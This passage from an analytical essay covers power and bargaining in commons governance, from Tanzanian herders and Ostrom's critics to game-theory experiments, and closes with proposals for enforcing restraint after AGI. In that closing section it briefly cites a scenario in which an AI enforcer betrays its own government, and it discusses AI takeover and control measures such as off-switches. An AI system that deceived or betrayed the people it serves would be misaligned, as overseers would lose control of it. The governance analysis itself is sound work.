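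National policy had already put herders at a disadvantage in the competition. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, reports that the government placed national identity above ethnic identity, so local groups could no longer use ethnicity to keep outsiders from settling, and migration became easier. The government also favoured farming over herding. It targeted Usangu for irrigation and gave this priority regardless of the herders' needs or rights.

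People in Usangu deal with customary authorities, state bodies and mixtures of the two. One mixture is the Sungusungu, a herders' security institution whose development Cleaver, Franks and colleagues (2013) traced in *Institutions, Security, and Pastoralism*. The researchers disagree about whether this variety of institutions helps weak users, and Cleaver and de Koning set out the three readings.

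Els Lecoutere studied irrigation and found less conflict than she had expected. She concluded that having several institutions to draw on could help some people settle disputes creatively, though she thought less powerful users were not always able to take part. Rie Odgaard, who studied land and water over a longer period, found that custom and state law combined to put herders, poor women and fishing people at a double disadvantage. Cleaver and her colleagues found that herders chose among institutions and adapted some to their own ends, but that this was not enough to overcome state policies and economic trends that restricted their way of life.

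These readings can be reconciled. Suppose a herder's claim to a watering place has a 30 per cent chance of success with customary elders and, independently, the same chance with the district office. If approval from either is enough, his chance is 51 per cent. If he needs both, it is 9 per cent. Adding an institution therefore helps him if it can approve his claim on its own, but harms him if it can block a claim the other has approved. If the elders and officials share a low opinion of herders, their decisions are not independent. In the extreme case where they always agree, his chance is 30 per cent under either rule, and the second institution only adds a trip.

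A later project shows how hard it was to include herders even when organisers tried. From 2011 to 2016, the conservation organisation WWF used British aid money to run the Sustainable Water Access, Use and Management project in the Great Ruaha catchment. Its staff held workshops for ministries, farmers, park managers and others, and sought out marginal groups. A 2016 evaluation found better coordination and a larger role for some of these groups, but the project had not secured significant representation of herders.

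Cleaver and Whaley attribute this partly to widespread stories that blame herders for using up the land and water. They argue that these stories influenced the project without anyone intending it, and government and donors backed the priority of irrigation with large sums. This is plausible, but the project's record alone does not separate the effect of prejudice from that of practical obstacles. Herders who move with their animals may struggle to attend a series of workshops, and local participation ran partly through water user associations, which were incomplete and short of capacity.

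The law prohibited farming on the banks and beds of streams, and workshop participants agreed to protect water sources, yet local people universally farmed there. Cleaver and Whaley note that the chair of a water user association might well be farming a riverbank himself. Farmers could give respectable reasons for breaking the rules, citing hunger, their ancestors' practice, their rights as citizens and the national priority on food, while herders were blamed for the state of the land.

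Elinor Ostrom relied on courts to correct local tyranny, but their record in Tanzania is mixed. In *Of Land and Legitimacy*, Askew, Maganga and Odgaard studied two land cases and found that elites, including the government, could use greater wealth and better lawyers to acquire land illegitimately. The Maasai defendants nevertheless won both cases, though at considerable cost, and the researchers credit an unusual mix of pressures and personalities that other herders cannot count on.

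The Usangu case supports the critics' view that formal openness does little for people whom everyone else regards as a problem. It gives less support to the idea that self-governance causes their disadvantage, because some of the heaviest pressure on the herders came from national policy. Nothing in the case suggests that more control by the national government would have served them better.

### Prediction or hindsight

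The mechanism is persuasive after the event, but it is less clear what a critical institutionalist would have predicted beforehand. According to De Koning, when outsiders introduce formal institutions into a village, people combine them with existing ones, alter them to fit their needs, or assert their own traditions against them. These three responses cover nearly everything the villagers might do except adopt the new rules exactly as written.

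Bricolage does not always favour the old elite either. De Koning found that peasant farmers in Bolivia adopted an NGO's forest management plan and treated it as a substitute for title to their land. In northern Sweden, three coastal villages formed the Coastal Ring to resist what they saw as state interference, after the European Union's conservation network took in the mouth of the Kalix River. They modelled it on the *byalag*, an ancient village institution open only to landowners. Cleaver and Whaley report that the villagers opened the Coastal Ring to anyone who lived in the area or had a local connection. The villagers also told stories of a harmonious past that played down old differences and the fact that some members were newcomers. This appeal to tradition legitimised a wider membership, although the same process is supposed to explain exclusion elsewhere.

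Cleaver and Whaley can accept this, because they attach no inherent value to institutions made by bricolage and judge each by its results. They also say, however, that institutions which last are commonly seen to reproduce unequal access. That is a claim about frequency, and case studies that researchers choose as illustrations cannot establish it. (Measured rates of capture are a separate body of evidence.)

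Lukes's third form of power is especially hard to test, because a critic can call poor villagers' protests resistance and take their silence as a sign that they have come to accept their place. The political scientist James Scott offered a simpler explanation for much of this silence in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), his study of a Malaysian rice village. Poor people often see that an arrangement is unfair but have good reasons not to tell the rich so. Researchers can partly separate these possibilities by asking people in private. If villagers complain then but never at meetings, that suggests caution. Those who don't complain even in private may have had their beliefs shaped by the powerful, or they may really consent.

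Critical institutionalists could make riskier predictions. Before a village elects its canal committee, a researcher could record who owns the most land, who holds religious or political office and who is related to the headman. She could then see who gets elected and whose late payments the committee forgives. If the theory is right, the people with authority on the committee should largely be those who had authority before, and this overlap should be greater in committees that survive than in those that collapse. Less overlap in the surviving committees would count against the theory.

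This prediction matters for Ostrom's side too, because she derived her design principles from long-lasting commons. If committees last partly because they suit the existing hierarchy, some features of these commons may benefit the hierarchy but do little for the resource. An institution can also last without doing its job. Cleaver and de Koning discuss a water users' association in the Peruvian Andes that did not carry out its water management tasks but survived and remained influential because it was useful to local people in other ways.

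The complexity of this research also makes it hard for officials to act on, as the school openly admits. Hall and colleagues call the challenge "making complexity legible", and Cleaver and de Koning say it reduces the work's reach among policy-makers. When Hans Komakech, one of the researchers, tried to map the institutions of a whole river basin, he found the task unworkably complex. He decided instead to follow the water and record whatever he met along the way, which an official writing one set of regulations for several thousand villages cannot do.

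A project can work through the people who already have authority and probably get its pump maintained, or it can try to work around them and risk setting up a committee that nobody obeys. Cleaver and Whaley present this dilemma as an open challenge for anyone planning an intervention. Ostrom's principles at least give planners something concrete to act on, even if the critics are right that officials have too often turned them into a checklist.

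### Adding power to Ostrom's framework

Ostrom did leave some room for power, since her minimum coalition, K, can be a small elite that imposes rules on everyone else. In 2007 she and Frank van Laerhoven also urged commons researchers to deal more explicitly with complexity and institutional change. But her account takes K as given and does not explain why those five households have the decisive say, or why the others put up with it.

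Several scholars have tried to fix this problem within Ostrom's main analytical tool, the Institutional Analysis and Development framework. Researchers who use it start with a situation in which people's choices affect one another, such as a meeting to divide a canal's water. They list who takes part, what each participant may do, what each knows and what each stands to gain. They then explain the situation by three background factors (the physical setting, the character of the community and the rules in use) and trace the outcomes, which may in turn change those factors.

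Floriane Clement proposed a "politicised" version of Ostrom's framework in 2010. She added political economy to the background factors, which gave power and interests an explicit place, as Whaley (2018) explains in *The Critical Institutional Analysis and Development (CIAD) Framework*. A researcher at the canal meeting would now have to look at national crop subsidies, land law and how the present owners acquired their land. In *Integrating power in institutional analysis* (2016), Prakash Kashwan kept closer to Ostrom's starting point and tried to build power in from the level of individual actors.

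Whaley's framework departs further from the original and has five background categories: the biophysical and material world, political economy, social attributes, discourse, and rules and norms. He draws dotted lines between them because he thinks they overlap. Gender, for instance, involves bodies, social position and the way people talk. He also wants researchers to look beyond the committee to weddings, funerals, clubs and pubs, where people form and negotiate the norms they later bring to meetings.

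These revisions answer the complaint that Ostrom's framework gave power no explicit place, but they are weaker as theories of capture. Whaley dropped the game theory that underlay the original framework and describes his own as a heuristic device, meant to suggest questions and methods. A researcher who uses it will ask about the headman's relatives, but she cannot use it to estimate how much extra water they are likely to get. The older models could give such an estimate, but only by assuming that people know what they want, which Lukes's third form of power puts in doubt. No version so far seems to both account for that doubt and make predictions precise enough to be proved wrong.

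Haller agrees with critical institutionalism that Ostrom neglected or even played down politics, but he thinks Cleaver's emphasis on the messiness of local life hides how carefully people calculate and scheme. He points out that the economist Douglass North and the anthropologist Jean Ensminger had already treated institutions as products of bargaining power in the early 1990s, so studying incentives never required ignoring power.

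Haller's proposed merger starts with a change outside the village, such as a rise in crop or land prices. This strengthens the bargaining position of some people, who choose whichever customary or official rules suit them best and then find an ideology to justify the choice. Haller applies the approach to litigation in Zambia over a pasture that was to become an irrigation scheme. His account suggests a sequence that a researcher could check against dates. If the price of irrigated land rises, people who stand to gain from irrigation should begin to invoke different rules, and talk of herders as wasteful or backward should become more common at the same time. If that talk was just as common long before the price changed, something else must explain the ideology.

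## The case that common rules record bargaining power

Long before Haller proposed his merger, the political scientist Jack Knight based a general theory of institutions on bargaining power in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992). He argued that people try to get the larger share for themselves, and that social institutions are a by-product of that conflict. He rejected explanations in which people create rules because the rules benefit the whole group.

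Ostrom's account of rule change does not explain why five particular households can decide for a whole village. Knight would answer that those households would be hurt least if no agreement were reached.

### From holding out to having a rule

Knight's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who deal with one another repeatedly do better with a shared rule than with none. Several rules would work, and each divides the gains differently.
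2. Each person wants the rule that gives her the most, whether or not it gives the group the most.
3. Some people have better fallback payoffs than others, so a breakdown costs them less.
4. They can therefore hold out for the rule they prefer, and the others give way.
5. When the same kinds of people meet many times with the same result, everyone comes to expect it, and the expectation becomes a rule.

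The fourth step depends on how much risk each side can bear. Suppose two farmers quarrel over who waters first. Going first is worth 7 and going second is worth 3. If neither gives way, the rich farmer can use her own well and still get 2, while the poor farmer gets 0. Either could settle for second place, or insist on going first and hope the other yields. If q is the chance that the other yields and d is the fallback payoff, insisting is worthwhile when

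7q + d(1 − q) > 3

The rich farmer should insist if she sees more than a 20 per cent chance that her neighbour will yield. The poor farmer needs a chance of about 43 per cent, and he has little reason to think it is that high, because he knows about the well.

After enough quarrels like this, villagers expect richer farmers to water first. A rich farmer without a well may then go first too, although she couldn't have held out for it herself. Nobody has to enforce the rule, because a poor farmer who expects his richer neighbour to go first does best by waiting.

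Both farmers are better off than if they had kept quarrelling, but this doesn't show whether a rule arose to serve the group or its stronger members. Cases where the stronger members choose a rule that is worse for the group are better evidence. Suppose one rule gives the rich farmer 6 and the poor farmer 6, and another gives them 8 and 2. The second rule yields 2 less in total, but the rich farmer will hold out for it because it gives him 2 more.

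The poor farmer could offer the rich farmer 3 a season to accept the equal rule, which would leave her with 9 and him with 3. Both would gain, as in the earlier canal bargain. But once the equal rule is in force, he has a reason to stop paying. If she doesn't trust him to keep paying, the village gets the wasteful rule.

### People outside the deal

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford University, thought Knight was right to put power at the centre but had not gone far enough. In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), Moe complained that rational-choice theories treat institutions mainly as voluntary cooperation for mutual gain. He counted Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* among the works that apply this approach to politics. These theories often include power, but usually only to explain how the parties divide a gain. Moe found the same limitation in most of Knight's bargaining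 analysis, in which nobody loses.

Politics regularly produces losers. To create a government agency, the members of a legislative majority have to agree among themselves. Their agreement benefits all of them, but it also binds everyone else. A dissatisfied customer can take her business elsewhere, but a citizen who dislikes the agency usually cannot escape it without leaving the country. Moe argues that the majority's cooperation is real and that it also allows the winners to impose their will. Whether an institution benefits "everyone" therefore depends on whom we count as a party to it.

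Moe argued that it is hard to negotiate and enforce deals in which the losers pay the majority to drop a harmful plan, or the winners of a good plan compensate those it hurts. The rich farmer doubted the promised payments for much the same reason. When the winners can pass their plan without the losers' support, they also have no need to compensate them.

Moe used a robbery to show how a choice can be both voluntary and coerced. A victim told "your money or your life" hands over his wallet because he prefers to live. An economist could call this a voluntary exchange, since the victim chose the better of two options. It was also coerced, because the robber took away a third option, keeping both his money and his life. Moe called this agenda control. The term also covers keeping a rival proposal from coming up for a decision, which Lukes counted as a form of power.

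### Joining freely and losing

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber had found the first kind of agenda control in relations between states. He argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a state can join an international institution voluntarily and still end up worse off than before the institution existed. This contradicts a common argument in his field, which Moe attributes to Robert Keohane, that powerful states may design such institutions for their own ends but other states join only because they benefit.

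Suppose two strong states are considering a pact, and a weak state would rather keep things as they are.

| | Weak state gets | Each strong state gets |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | 5 | 10 |
| Pact between the two strong states only | 2 | 12 |
| Pact among all three | 3 | 13 |

The weak state would prefer its original payoff of 5, but that is no longer available once the strong states sign. It can stay outside and get 2 or join and get 3, so it joins, even though this leaves it 2 worse off than before. Nobody threatened it, and it will not leave later because its payoff would fall to 2.

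The strong states here have what Gruber called go-it-alone power, which depends on each of them getting more from a pact of two than from no pact. If the pact of two gave each of them only 9, the weak state could stay out and expect them to abandon the pact. Because it gives each of them 12, they would go ahead without the weak state.

In Knight's argument, the strong benefit because their fallback payoff is already better than everyone else's. In Gruber's, strong states go further by making a pact that lowers the weak state's fallback payoff from 5 to 2. The weak state will then accept any terms worth more than 2, although it would have rejected anything below 5 before the pact.

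This undermines the common inference that states gain from the institutions they belong to. Moe quotes scholars of international institutions who assumed that states would otherwise leave, but the weak state in the example loses and stays. Consent shows only that joining was better than the remaining alternatives, and the pact's designers may have chosen those alternatives.

It is harder to establish whether real pacts work this way. Gruber studied the North American Free Trade Agreement and European monetary cooperation. Moe warned that it is hard to calculate what each state expected to gain under arrangements that never happened. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance praised Gruber's insight into why states join but disagreed with his explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions.

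The comparison with the past can also mislead. If the weak state's position was already deteriorating and would soon have been worth 2.5 without any pact, membership at 3 is a small gain. If its original 5 came from a tariff that left its neighbours 8 worse off, some people will think it had no right to keep that 5. Gruber's argument shows that a willing member may have lost, but whether it did depends on what would have happened otherwise.

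### Where inequality defeats reciprocity

All this assumes that the strong will press their advantage. In repeated dealings they may hold back, because the others can retaliate by refusing to cooperate later. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) shows how much inequality this reciprocity can survive.

In their model, each of n players receives an endowment e every round and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. A multiplier r, which can differ between players, increases each contribution, and everyone then gets an equal share of the fund. Each multiplier is greater than 1 but less than n, so a contribution always helps the group and always costs the contributor. After each round there is a probability δ of another. Full cooperation can last only if, for every player i with something to give,

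δ · (1/n) · (sum of r × e for all the other players) ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n) · eᵢ

The left side is what she can expect from the others' contributions next round, and the right side is what she would save by keeping her own money now. As her endowment grows, she has more to gain by keeping it, and the others have less to retaliate with. In every game of this type, full cooperation becomes impossible once one player's share of the total wealth exceeds some threshold.

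For example, two players might have 100 tokens between them and a multiplier of 1.6. If they both contribute everything, the fund grows to 160 and each gets 80. If they started with 75 and 25, the richer player gains 5 and the poorer one gains 55. A player who started with more than 80 would be better off alone, so no threat to end cooperation can persuade her to contribute.

Hauser and colleagues then tested five versions of this two-player game. They recruited 436 people online, and 203 pairs finished. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50 per cent chance of happening. Players knew each other's endowments and multipliers and saw each other's contributions after every round. The last column below shows the condition above applied to each version.

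| Version | Endowments | Multipliers | Lowest δ at which full cooperation can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | Impossible at any δ |

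The results fit the theory well at the extremes. Of the five versions, pairs created the largest surplus when the richer player was also more productive, and cooperation quickly broke down when the richer player was less productive. Inequality was therefore not always harmful, since the effect of the same 75–25 split depended on which player held the 75. A less productive player loses more on every token she contributes, so cooperation is easier to sustain when she has few tokens to withhold.

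In the most successful version, when the poorer player gave everything, the richer player usually did too, which meant giving three times as many tokens. In the least successful version, the richer player often matched only the number of tokens the poorer player gave. Richer players in both versions could claim to be matching their partner, but those who matched only the number gave far fewer tokens.

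A player whose partner contributes nothing can always keep her own endowment, so in this game a richer player also has a better fallback. But the experiment did not test Knight's main claim, because the players could not change the rule of equal shares. Suppose one player has 90 tokens and the other 10, again with a multiplier of 1.6. Under equal shares, the rich player refuses to cooperate. If they instead divided the fund in proportion to what they put in, full contribution would give them 144 and 16 tokens, 60 per cent more than each would have alone. Extreme inequality may therefore prevent cooperation under equal shares but still allow it under a rule that favours the rich, much as Knight would expect.

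### Bosses and kings

The rich players in that experiment could withhold their own money but could not take anyone else's. Near the end of her career, Ostrom helped to test the more dangerous power to take from others, working with the economist James Cox (not the Cox who led the review of her design principles discussed earlier). *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker 2011) describes four-player games, each in two forms.

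In the provision form, each of four players starts with $10 and may contribute to a common fund. Every dollar contributed becomes $3, and the four share the fund equally. In the appropriation form, the fund starts with $120, and an ordinary player gains $1 for every $3 she removes. The possible final payoffs are the same in both forms, but players cooperate by creating a surplus in the first and by preserving one in the second.

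The researchers then varied who had power. In the baseline game, all four players moved at the same time. In the boss game, one player moved last, after seeing what the others had done. In the king game, the last player could also take as much as he liked of what the others had put in or left behind.

A king has much more to gain from selfishness than a boss does. In the provision form, if the first three players contribute everything, the fund holds $90. A boss who then contributes nothing ends up with $32.50, and the others get $22.50 each. A king who takes the whole fund ends up with $100 and leaves them nothing. If he contributes his $10 instead, all four get $30. Players who expect a selfish king will keep their money, and everyone, including the king, will finish with $10.

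*Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2013) compared a provision game, in which players create a shared fund, with an appropriation game, in which they take from an existing one. The two games had identical payoffs. Groups of equals did about as well in both, but when power was unequal, efficiency was significantly lower in the appropriation game. This is bad news for a commons, since a fishery or forest more closely resembles the existing fund.

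These were one-off games, so a king had no future cooperation to lose. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) later tested groups that played repeatedly. Unequal power still reduced efficiency, again more so in the appropriation game. The first movers earned less than the powerful player in the appropriation game but not in the provision game, where repetition may have helped them keep up.

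### What might hold the strong to a rule

Defenders of self-governance can reply that strong parties often want others' trust, which is harder to get if they break rules. Moe discusses a well-known example from the economists' side, Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that seventeenth-century English kings had trouble borrowing because nobody could make them repay. Once Parliament and independent courts had limited the Crown's power, lenders were willing to lend, and later monarchs could raise more money than earlier ones had.

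The example only partly supports the reply. Moe points out that the kings of the time fiercely resisted these limits, and that it took violence and revolution to overcome their resistance. Although the limits turned out to be profitable for the monarchy, opponents with force of their own had to impose them.

Reputation has a similar weakness. Suppose a landowner can gain 20 by cheating one neighbour, and her dealings with ten others earn her 3 each per season. If all ten refuse to deal with her for a season, she loses 30, so she does better by keeping her word. But this threat works only if they hear about the cheating, care about it and can do without her. If they depend on her for loans, she can probably cheat safely. Reputation restrains her most where her neighbours' fallback payoffs are already fairly good.

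Norms of fairness do not depend on calculation in the same way. *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that inequality gave people mismatched expectations and slowed their agreement on good outcomes, but that their preference for fairness remained strong. That preference could lead a strong party to ask for less than it could get. People can still disagree about which norm is fair, as the two ways of matching contributions in the Hauser experiment suggest, and a powerful party may be able to choose the norm that requires it to give up the least.

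*Distributional Disputes and Civil Conflict*, by the economist Herschel Grossman, analyses when two social classes can settle their disputes under a constitution that enforces itself. Such a settlement is easier if neither class would have a big advantage in a civil war, if war would be costly compared with what the winner could seize, and if both classes care a great deal about the future. The last two conditions can restrain a strong class to some extent, but the first is met only when neither class is much stronger than the other.

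A different reply is that institutions can outlast the balance of power that produced them. Moe himself explains that creating an agency in the United States takes a broad coalition, because a bill must pass several points at which opponents can block it. A bill to abolish the agency must pass the same points, so a much smaller group that controls just one of them can protect the agency long after the original coalition has gone. Institutions can also change what people are able to do next. The sociologist Neil Fligstein notes in *Fields, Power and Social Skill* that theories of institutions broadly agree that powerful groups make the rules, but existing rules then constrain some actors and enable others.

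Bargaining theory is compatible with some delay between a shift in power and a change in the rules. If a landowner gets 8 under the old rule, could now win 10 under a new one, and would spend 3 on the fight, she will leave the old rule alone. If she could win 12, she will fight. On this view, rules should stay fixed for long periods and then change abruptly when the gain from a new rule exceeds the cost of fighting for it. The present international order may be in one of these fixed periods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes "persistent resilience" alongside rivalry and defection by the major powers, but also calls continued integration a fragile ballast.

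Durable rules don't necessarily help the weak, because a rule that favours landlords is as hard to repeal as one that protects tenants. Blocking a repeal also works only against opponents who follow legislative procedure, since a party that can ignore the legislature doesn't need to win a vote there.

### What fallback payoffs leave unexplained

Like bricolage, bargaining power is easy to find after the event. If a researcher judges a landowner's strength by how well she does under the rules, every rule will appear to reflect power. The researcher needs a separate measure of what each party could get without the rule, such as whether they have a private well or enough grain to last a bad year. Even with good measures, the strong would usually accept any of several rules, and the theory does little to explain why a village chose one of them. For example, it does not explain why the Taos irrigators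 set aside division by landholding when water runs short.

The theory also tends to treat "the strong" as a single actor. Moe's majority is powerful only because its members managed to cooperate, even though each had reasons to let the others do the work or to defect to a rival coalition. Ten poor farmers may be stronger than one rich farmer, but only if they can organise. We can't predict whether they will from their separate fallback payoffs. To explain it, we need to study trust, communication and monitoring, as Ostrom did for most of her career.

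James Cox's experiments raise a more specific problem. Groups with a king did worse when the surplus was already there to take than when they had to create it. The king had the same power in both forms of the game, and everyone faced the same possible payoffs, so a theory based only on payoffs and bargaining power predicts no difference between them. A theory that assumes a fixed taste for equality also predicts no difference. Theories of reciprocity can explain the result, because in them people respond to what others have done as well as to what they stand to gain.

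## Who would enforce restraint after AGI

In the king experiments, the last player could take everything because nobody moved after him. Proposals for restraint after AGI differ mainly over who could still act once the strongest party has broken the rules. Some people expect a single enforcer. Others would have rivals threaten one another's AI projects, and still others think many independent powers could hold each other to restraint indefinitely.

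Much of the argument concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one country could disable the others' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, with little retaliation. An outcome is unipolar if one party gains that advantage and uses it to control the future, and multipolar if nobody does. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates that the leading AI project is twice as likely to try for a unipolar outcome as for a multipolar one. It gives a unipolar attempt a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe, because rushing leads a project to neglect safety, and a multipolar attempt three in four. Together these odds imply about a 17 per cent chance of a unipolar world, 25 per cent of a multipolar one and 58 per cent of a catastrophe that destroys or disempowers humanity. They are one writer's guesses, and a different guess could change which world is more likely.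 If unipolar attempts avoided catastrophe two times in five, the chance of a unipolar world would rise to 27 per cent, above that of a multipolar one.

The labels can also mislead, because two people who both favour a "multipolar" future may want quite different things. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts a world as multipolar if the nuclear powers jointly build one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and it serves all their governments. If that system held all the decisive force, the world would have a single enforcer, owned jointly by those powers.

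### A monopoly of force, then a pause

Some people expect a single enforcer to emerge because they find the alternative implausible. Without one, hostile powers would have to keep arming and improving their AI systems forever, and either nobody would ever gain a decisive lead or everyone who gained one would decline to use it. These people expect that one side will eventually win a war, or that the powers will hand their weapons to a common system by treaty. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes another route. If AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government.

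Some people who expect this monopoly of force find it alarming and would prefer states to stop AI development before it forms and let the world change at its usual pace. If that fails, they argue, humanity should at least stop once a single enforcer exists, because there would be no rival left to race against.

Their main reason is that keeping the peace requires less of an AI system than designing its successors does. A peacekeeping system would have narrow orders, such as stopping anyone from building superintelligence and stopping the major powers from invading each other. If people let AI development continue, each generation of systems would have to design a wiser one, through changes in thinking that no human could follow. We might trust many copies of a decent person to guard a border, but not to decide what should fill the galaxies.

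Under the proposal, nuclear states would keep their sovereignty, and perhaps get a larger share of resources, in return for dismantling their arsenals. If they refused, the enforcer would disable the weapons or defend against them. AI systems would monitor every country for dangerous projects, preferably with technology that protected privacy. Everyone would have the right to emigrate. A default schedule would guard against permanent stagnation. For example, people might build the next generation of AI after 100 years and send the first colonising ship to another star after 200, unless 80 per cent of the population voted against the step when the time came.

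A weak state would have most of its influence before the enforcer took over. The arrangement would be stable only if even a great power could not switch off the surveillance on its own territory, so a weak state could not do so either. One suggested rule would let the pause end if all the major powers agreed. In Ostrom's terms, the major powers would then be the minimum coalition K. Each of them could block a change, and the other states would have no say. If the enforcer emerged from a war, the victor could write the rules alone, and advocates of the pause could only hope that the victor would be magnanimous.

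Sceptics doubt that a single enforcer will emerge. They point out that around 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected global war, a population collapse or a world government by 2000, none of which happened. Those who do expect a single enforcer reply that weapons changed less than Russell expected, since nobody built a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, and that AI will bring back rapid change. But the lack of a defence was partly a choice, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited missile defences. The two rivals restrained themselves with no authority above them.

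### Bargains that AI systems could enforce

In a related argument, AI systems would make rivals' promises credible. It builds on work by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, who asked why states fight when settling would spare both sides the losses of war.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger would win a war with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth an expected 70 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker one, so both prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 to war. If they split the 20 they save by not fighting equally, the stronger gets 80 and the weaker gets 20.

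But suppose the settlement requires the weaker state to disarm. The stronger state could then seize everything, losing, say, 5 in the process, and finish with 95 instead of 80. The weaker state expects this and keeps its weapons. An enforcer that could impose a penalty of more than 15 would remove the incentive to seize. Courts and police do this within a country, but rival powers have never trusted a global body with enough force to punish them.

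Supporters think rival states might come to trust an AI enforcer. The states could train it together, inspect its workings and keep it in joint custody, none of which they can do with a human official. They might start with small agreements and extend them. Leaders would also be used to relying on AI by then, because it would already run much of their armed forces.

Supporters admit that verification is difficult. People cannot read an AI system's future behaviour from its internal numbers, and one side might sabotage a system that both had trained. A joint enforcer could go wrong as in one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, where American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty but the Chinese system betrays its own government. Supporters reply that verification only has to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative, which might be war or falling hopelessly behind within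 months. Another objection is that a frightened state might attack before the deal was ready. Faster AI progress gives states more reason to negotiate but also more reason to strike first, and nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger.

Even perfect enforcement would leave bargaining power where it was. In the example, each side's share of the 100 is the same as its chance of winning the war. If the stronger state's chance rises to 95 per cent, the settlement gives it 95 and leaves the weaker state with 5, and the enforcer then protects that division for as long as it lasts. Supporters concede that the settlement would serve whoever held power when the parties made it. They add that if AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could dispossess everyone else, their own citizens included. One way to get a more even split is to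 agree before anyone knows who will be strongest, as the United States and China do in a sketch from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*

### Threats to disable a rival's project

Mutual deterrence doesn't require a common enforcer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival's lead endanger its survival. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

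States would watch one another's projects through espionage and make clear how they might respond to a bid for dominance. They could begin with cyberattacks, then disrupt chip supplies, and in the extreme case fire missiles at data centres. To make this standoff more orderly, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested, for instance, that states might keep their AI facilities easy to disable and share control of off-switches for the most destabilising projects.

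Under this arrangement each capable state decides for itself what it will not tolerate. A weak state with no means of sabotage has to hope that a stronger one objects to the same things. But two powers that deter each other from seeking world dominance can still leave each other free to mistreat smaller neighbours.

The threat also depends on finding the project in time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* reports that foreign governments first inspected the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme two years after a defector revealed it. The programme employed about 40,000 people, and Western intelligence had greatly underestimated its size. An AI project might need far fewer people, and less hardware each year. By one estimate, better methods let AI developers get about ten times as much from the same hardware every year. If that pace held, a project that needs 100,000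 chips today could get the same results with 100 chips in three years, and inspectors who looked only for very large data centres would miss it.

For these reasons, some people see deterrence as a transitional stage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes rivals who use it to keep each other from pulling ahead until they can sign a treaty that AI systems enforce. According to the same piece, a standoff is unlikely to delay superintelligence by more than a few decades, which may be too short for a long reflection.

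### Pooled compute and shared off-switches

A multi-sovereign version of deterrence is meant to solve the detection problem by bringing the hardware together. States would move most of the world's advanced computing power to a few remote sites under an international body, which would develop AI there, monitor how members used it and share the resulting technology. Quotas would divide access to the computing power, partly by population and need, so that the country with the most chips at the start would lose some of its advantage.

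Penalties would increase with the severity of the offence, much as Ostrom's fifth principle recommends. A state would lose access to the best AI models for a minor violation and could lose part of its general computing power for a grave one. Heavier penalties would require votes from more members.

Such a body would be a target for capture, since whoever ran it would control most of the world's compute. The proposal therefore restricts the body's own use of advanced AI to specified purposes, gives its leaders fixed terms and lets a parliament dismiss the executive. A large enough minority of members could pause AI progress even if the body objected. Members would also hold remote off-switches for the hardware, and perhaps 30 per cent of members acting together could trigger them. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb the sites that house the hardware, which is one reason to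 build them far from cities.

The power of small states would depend on the voting rule. With 20 members and equal votes, any six could shut down a dangerous project, whatever the largest member wanted. If votes followed ownership of compute and one state owned 75 per cent, the other 19 together would not have enough votes to do so. The largest state would therefore have a reason to ask for weighted votes before it joined. But even with equal votes, a powerful state with six dependent allies could have them shut down a project that the other members supported, so equal votes protect small states only if those states vote independently.

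It is not clear why the leading AI powers would join. Under the proposal, France, Britain and other European states would warn them that building AI beyond certain thresholds outside a common framework threatened everyone's security. If warnings failed, the European states could escalate to trade restrictions, cyberattacks, sabotage and, in the extreme case, missile strikes. The argument for this approach is that cooperation would benefit the leading powers too, but even its advocates are unsure whether it would do more good than harm. If it worked, it would be an example of Moe's agenda control, because the leading powers would join after others had made it impossible to carry on undisturbed. The approach also relies heavily on French and British nuclear weapons. A member without comparable weapons would have a vote and a share in the off-switches, but no independent way to act if a strong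 state removed the switches from its own chips.

### Orders that stay plural

AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that a single enforcer may seem inevitable partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* similarly observes that most scenarios in which AGI arrives soon lean towards centralisation, and invites people to work out alternatives.

Ngo's *distributed vs centralized agents* compares two ways for a group to act together. A centralised group is more efficient, but an enemy can defeat it by deceiving or corrupting its leader. A distributed group has no single point of failure. Its members coordinate through shared habits such as honesty, even if they want different things. For example, people in a small town may pay for goods by leaving money in an unattended box. Citizens who all hate a dictator may be unable to act until each knows how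 the others feel, and they can learn this more easily if they can rely on one another's word. Ngo concedes that robustness is hard to define formally, since it means coping with events that nobody predicted.

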